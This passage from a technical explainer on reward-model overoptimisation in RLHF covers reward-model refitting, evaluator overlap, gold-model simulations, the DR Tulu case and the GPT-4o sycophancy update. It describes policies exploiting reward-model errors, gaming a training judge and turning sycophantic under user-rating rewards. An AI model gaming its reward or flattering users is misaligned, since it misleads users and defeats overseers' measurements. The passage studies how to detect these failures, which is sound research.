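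Su and colleagues could treat every generated video as worse than a good real one, which gave them unlimited pairs without new human labels. For text, this assumption can fail early. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers usually preferred the trained policy's summaries to the ones the posters wrote, so pairs that always favoured the human summary would mostly have been wrong.

Other systems update only part of the evaluator. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training a model that writes a rubric for each question, while the judge that applies the rubrics stays fixed. The rubric writer is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the policy's outputs correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to a reward model that writes critiques before judging. A second model scores those critiques. In each iteration, the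 researchers recalibrate this second model on one part of the data before using it on the rest, so that the newest critiques aren't scored by a model fitted to older ones.

### When both models settle on the same error

Refitting the reward model can make it agree with the policy even when both are wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained together often develop the same blind spots. The risk is greatest when the new labels come from the policy's own outputs or from a closely related model.

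Suppose the labeller in the straight-line example overvalues detail and scores responses by 3z − z² instead of the true reward, 2z − z². Each refitted line then has a slope of 3 − 2m, and with small enough updates the policy settles at m = 1.5. The reward model there is performatively stable and gives the same direction for every further update as the labeller's scores. The true reward is 0.69, compared with a best possible 0.94, and more labels from the same labeller would not reveal the shortfall.

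Refreshing the reward model removes only the errors that the new labels can expose. Human labellers have biases too, but when the reward model learns from the policy's own judgements, there is no independent check on the policy. A sensible precaution is to keep a small held-out set of labels from people, or from a judge unrelated to both models. The pairs where the refreshed reward model disagrees with these labels are especially useful to examine, since average agreement can stay high while the policy learns to exploit one kind of error.

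### A schedule for refreshing the reward model

Old pairs don't need relabelling just because the policy has changed, although they become less useful once the policy no longer produces responses like them. Relabelling makes sense when the labelling instructions or the judge have changed, or when the outside check reveals a systematic mistake.

New labels should go mainly to pairs of responses generated by the latest policy, on prompts it will train on. A smaller share can usefully go to pairs that set its highest-scoring responses against random ones, or its responses against those of the best earlier checkpoint. A team with 20,000 labels might use 8,000 for the starting policy and 4,000 for each of three later ones, holding back 500 per round for testing. This split is only a starting point, because none of these experiments compares ways of dividing labels between rounds. The larger first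 batch avoids training the first policy against a very weak reward model.

The time to refit is before the policy has clearly overoptimised, because a damaged policy is so hard to recover. Two measurements on fresh labels can trigger it:

- The current policy no longer beats the best earlier checkpoint.
- The reward model's accuracy on new pairs is clearly lower than on held-out pairs from the previous round. With 500 pairs in each set and accuracy near 65%, the drop has to be about six points to stand out from sampling error.

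The second measurement can wrongly suggest that the reward model is failing, since a better policy may write responses that are harder for anyone to tell apart. Checking how often two labellers agree on the new pairs helps to distinguish the two cases. Compute is rarely the obstacle to refitting the reward model. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a refit took 52 minutes and each stage of policy training that followed took 169 minutes.

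| Item | At each refit |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Keep the old ones and add the new ones |
| Reward model | Start again from the same base model and fit it to all the pairs |
| Policy | Restart from the fine-tuned model, or from an earlier checkpoint that fresh labels show to be sound |
| KL reference | Use the model from which the policy restarts |
| PPO value network and optimiser state | Reset both, and allow time for the value network to recover |
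| Rollouts already scored | Rescore them with the new reward model or discard them |
| Score offsets and caps | Recompute them, since raw scores from two reward models are not comparable |

Pooling also keeps early, poor responses in the data, which the reward model needs if the team later reuses it to train a fresh policy. If the pool becomes too large to train on, the team can reasonably use a sample from all rounds instead.

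Three rounds of refitting are a reasonable initial plan, since gains in the repeated-refitting experiments on language models mostly flattened or reversed after three or four rounds. Another round is worth collecting labels for only if an independent judge preferred the policy from the last round to the one before it.

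## Measuring the result when the true reward cannot be observed

Deciding when to stop training, or whether to refit or reuse a reward model, requires knowing whether the policy has really improved. The training score can't show this, and human judgement is expensive and often inconsistent. Researchers therefore use substitute measures, which are misleading to the extent that they share the reward model's mistakes.

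The earlier example of selecting the best of 1,000 responses makes this precise. When quality and scoring errors varied equally, the selected response scored 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 was quality and 2.3 was error. Suppose a second evaluator, with errors of the same size, now grades the selected responses. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, then

average grade = 2.3 + 2.3ρ.

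When the evaluator's errors are uncorrelated with the reward model's (ρ = 0), the average grade is correct, even though each grade is as noisy as the reward model's score. With ρ = 0.5, the average grade is 3.4. It is also 3.4 for an evaluator whose errors are half as large but perfectly correlated with the reward model's. Grading more responses averages out independent errors but not shared ones, so an accurate evaluator that shares the reward model's errors can be a worse check than a noisy, independent one.

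### What each substitute can share with the training reward

Within a simulation, a gold reward model makes no errors, because its score is the true reward by definition. The result is less reliable as evidence about people. Wherever the gold model differs from people, the proxy learns the difference from the gold model's labels, and that difference then counts as quality in the gold score.

A language model used as a judge can share a base model, training data or a rubric with the reward model, and sometimes the two are the same model. Using a judge from another developer removes the most obvious overlap, but that judge may still share the reward model's bias toward long or confident answers.

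Benchmarks with an answer key don't depend on a judge's taste, but they cover only what a program can check, so a policy can score higher on mathematics while becoming worse to talk to. Benchmarks for open-ended writing mostly use a language model as the judge, which brings back the problem of overlap.

Human comparison is the measure closest to the goal, but human evaluators can have the same biases as the people who labelled the preference pairs. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, the same pool of 16 crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and evaluated the models. Labelling the pairs cost $3,000, and evaluating each model on 805 instructions cost another $242. With 805 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. An individual crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

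### How far to trust a gold-reward simulation

Gold models make it possible to take measurements that would be too expensive with human judges. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, more than a million in total. At the price *AlpacaFarm* gives for human comparisons, $300 per thousand, that many judgements would have cost about $300,000.

The labels are usually too consistent, though. When Aouad and colleagues replaced perfectly consistent labels with random Bradley–Terry choices, 33.6% of the labels changed. The peak true reward still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way, with a slightly looser fit (for the smallest proxy, R² fell from 0.99 to 0.95). This is reassuring about random noise around a single shared score, but human disagreement also has patterns, such as one group of labellers preferring brevity. Aouad and colleagues left tests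 with human preferences to future work.

To compare simulated and human labels, *AlpacaFarm* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and applied several training methods to it, using human labels in one set of runs and simulated labels in another. Thirteen annotators, built from different language models and prompts, produced the simulated labels, and 25% of the simulated labels used for training were flipped at random. People then evaluated the policies trained on human labels, and the same 13 annotators, without the flips, evaluated the others.

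The two procedures ranked the methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the ready-made models included for comparison. However, they ranked PPO and ChatGPT in opposite orders. Based on win rates against a common reference model, people slightly preferred the PPO policy (55.1%) to ChatGPT (52.9%), while the simulated annotators strongly preferred ChatGPT (61.4%) to the PPO policy (46.8%).

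A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did, but its labels led to different training results. With labels from people or from the 13 noisy annotators, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With GPT-4 labels, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. *AlpacaFarm* attributes the difference to how much the annotations vary. Its measure of how often an annotation departs from the majority of repeated annotations was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy annotators and only 0.1 for GPT-4.

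That explanation is plausible, but GPT-4 also evaluated the policies trained on its own labels. The missing decline could therefore come from cleaner training data, from errors the evaluator shared with the reward model, or from both. Human evaluations of the same policies would have helped distinguish these explanations. Clean labels don't always prevent a decline. Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent gold labels and still saw the gold score fall. A simulation is therefore more trustworthy for ranking methods than for predicting how far a policy can safely be optimised with human labels.

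Gold models also have blind spots. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing with a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on pairs of Reddit stories and the votes they received. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The gold model then labelled data for smaller judges, some of which gave a verdict immediately while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings.

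In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories written for the same prompt cannot detect repetition across prompts. People who compare one pair at a time would miss it too, so someone has to read a large batch of outputs together.

Raychev and colleagues also used a different, larger judge to compare the best checkpoints in two settings. It preferred the policy trained with the immediate judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive: 17 of 40 (42.5%) in one setting and 25 of 40 (62.5%) in the other. If the gold ratings follow the usual Elo scale, where a gap in points corresponds to a win rate, they imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. The second judge's rates are clearly lower, even allowing for the small samples.

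All the models, including the second judge, belong to the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. The gold model, which also answers without reasoning, might then agree with the immediate judges for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing the gold model with its original version on early and late policy outputs would test this, but they did not run that comparison.

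### What makes two runs hard to compare

Suppose we train two copies of the same policy, each with a different reward model, and a trusted panel later measures the true reward. The numbers are invented.

| Training steps | Run A, KL divergence | Run A, true reward | Run B, KL divergence | Run B, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 nats | 0.80 | 1 nat | 0.50 |
| 200 | 9 nats | 1.10 | 4 nats | 1.00 |
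| 400 | 16 nats | 1.30 | 9 nats | 1.25 |

At equal steps, run A leads every time. At equal KL divergence, run B leads 1.00 to 0.80 at 4 nats and 1.25 to 1.10 at 9 nats. Comparing at equal steps is better for a team with a fixed compute budget, while comparing at equal KL divergence is better for judging which reward model gives more improvement for the same amount of change in the policy.

Run A may have moved faster only because its reward model gives larger scores. Under the standard objective, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty weight β. Researchers can put the scores on a common scale before training, or tune β separately for each reward model. Similarly, Elo ratings from two evaluators in the creative-writing study aren't comparable, because each evaluator's ratings come from a separate fit.

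Real experiments often compare runs with different KL divergences. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, but the recorded KL divergence also rose from 0.06 to 0.89. The recorded values were smoothed, and some are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, so they are too rough for an exact comparison at equal KL divergence.

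Comparing runs at equal KL divergence is fair only if they have the same starting model and the same kind of optimiser, since best-of-N sampling needs much less divergence than PPO for the same gain. Averaging across seeds can also mislead when results are first grouped by KL divergence, as Wolf and colleagues did, because the averages at high divergence include only the seeds that moved that far from the starting model.

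Choosing each run's best checkpoint can also reverse a ranking. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy with a reasoning judge and another with a fine-tuned version of the same judge. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, higher than the other policy's peak. By step 460 it had dropped to 501, while the other policy was at 542.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overstate its quality, because the highest score is partly due to noise. The runs typically had 47 checkpoints. If all 47 were equally good and each measurement had independent noise, the highest score would be too high by about 2.2 standard deviations of that noise. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

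The number of seeds matters because a whole run can go well or badly by chance. With three seeds per method, a common choice, a difference between methods has to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds to be significant at the 5% level. With eight, about 1.1 times is enough. Raychev and colleagues gave confidence intervals for their ratings, but these come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include the variation that retraining would cause.

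Unequal tuning gives one method more chances to do well. This matters less when the losing method gets the extra tuning, as in Tang, Guo and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training. Response length can also create a false advantage, and it accounted for some of the gain in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work.

Comparisons that change several things at once are the hardest to interpret. In the creative-writing study, the immediate judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the results don't show whether the reasoning or the training method caused the difference. An experiment that changes both the policy and the reward model can't show which one caused a failure. Training every policy against every reward model, as Razin and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

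### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A reward model can look good on average and still be wrong about the few responses that training will favour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
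| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, score and quality correlate at 0.88, and the reward model ranks 92% of pairs of different responses correctly. Best-of-4 sampling raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-100 usually selects the third response and lowers average quality to 0.47.

Wolf and colleagues' comparison of full score distributions can reveal such problems. Every 300 training steps, they sampled the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model. They rescaled each set of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of how different two distributions are:

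MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(p, g).

Here *p* and *p′* are proxy scores for two different responses, *g* and *g′* are gold scores, and *k* measures similarity, equalling 1 for identical scores and falling towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), shown here with a width of 1. If the two distributions are the same, scores are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero apart from sampling noise.

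Suppose the proxy gives 90% of responses a score of −0.33 and the other 10% a score of 3, while the gold model gives the same two groups 0.33 and −3. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1, so those statistics do not distinguish them. MMD² is about 0.33, which reflects the difference between the proxy's few very high scores and the gold model's few very low ones.

MMD ignores which response received which score. If the gold model also gave 10% of responses a score of 3, but a different 10%, the MMD would be zero even though the models disagreed completely about which responses were best. Rescaling the scores also hides a constant overestimate, so the average scores still need reporting.

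A simple additional check is to sort the policy's responses by reward model score, divide them into ten groups and report an independent evaluator's average grade for each. If the average grade rises through the first nine groups but falls in the highest-scoring one, the reward model is overrating the responses that further training will make more common.

### DR Tulu: a higher training reward and worse reports

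In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to search the web and write long reports with citations. GPT-4.1-mini scored each report against a rubric for its question, and during training another model added criteria based on the agent's latest reports.

One training run started from the original Qwen3 model, and another started from a version first fine-tuned on about 16,000 examples of research written by GPT-5. The run without fine-tuning earned a higher training reward but scored far lower on average across three outside benchmarks. It also used many more searches and other tool calls.

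The three benchmarks used GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models as judges, whereas training used GPT-4.1-mini. Shao and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to score well with the training judge in particular. They also point out that the benchmarks use different rubrics, and that a weaker starting model may write so few good reports that the judge distinguishes between its reports by superficial features. Because each run generated some of its own criteria, the two training rewards were also on slightly different scales.

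Another of their experiments gives some evidence against judge mismatch as the main cause. They replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, both as the judge and as the writer of new criteria. After 1,000 steps, average performance on four benchmarks had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models. One of the benchmarks, ResearchQA, used GPT-4.1-mini as its judge, so it should favour the policy trained with that judge. That policy led by 1.0 point on ResearchQA, and by 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 points on the other three. These are single runs, but the lead was not unusually large on the benchmark that shared the policy's judge.

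Within a single run, checkpoints with a higher training reward usually had better benchmark results. So the reward was useful for comparing checkpoints from the same starting model, but not for choosing between the two starting models. Scoring saved reports from both runs with every judge on one fixed set of rubrics would show how much of the reversal came from the judge.

Shao and colleagues also measured how repeatable such evaluations are. When GPT-4.1 graded the same answers twice, the average scores changed by no more than about 0.3 points on the long-form benchmarks. When an agent answered the same questions again, individual scores changed by about 17 points on HealthBench and 10 on ResearchQA. One cause is that search results vary. When the researchers repeated a search almost immediately, an average of only 7.7 of the top ten results were the same. Generating new answers is therefore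 a much better test of repeatability than regrading old ones.

### GPT-4o: an update that passed most of its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

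According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

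The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Those tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better on both the training signal and the A/B test.

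Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they had not specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to letting qualitative concerns block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much user ratings contributed to the problem. The evidence that the tests failed is stronger. The most useful warning came from the evaluators whose measurements were the least precise but did not depend on user ratings.

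### A minimum reporting list

An experiment on reward model transfer should report at least the following:

- **Models and overlap:** the base model and size of the policy, the reward model and every evaluator, with any training data, labellers or rubrics they share.
- **Preference pairs:** how many there are, which models wrote the responses, who labelled them and how often labellers agree. For simulated labels, include the amount and type of noise.
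- **Rollouts:** which version of the policy wrote them, and how many updates old they were when used.
- **Training:** the algorithm, starting checkpoint, KL reference and penalty weight, score scaling, number of samples and number of settings tried for each method.
- **Full curves:** the training score, independent evaluation, KL divergence and response length at every checkpoint, including the last.
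- **Checkpoint choice:** the rule for picking a checkpoint, fixed in advance, and results on prompts that played no part in the choice.
- **Seeds:** separate counts for reward model training and policy training, with the result of every run, including failures.
- **Reward model accuracy:** results on responses from both the starting and the final policy, with the highest-scoring tenth shown separately.
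- **Transfer:** results for the original policy and for new policies trained on the same frozen reward, changing one component at a time.
- **Outside check:** a few hundred human comparisons or a judge from a different model family, plus a sample of final responses large enough to reveal repetition.
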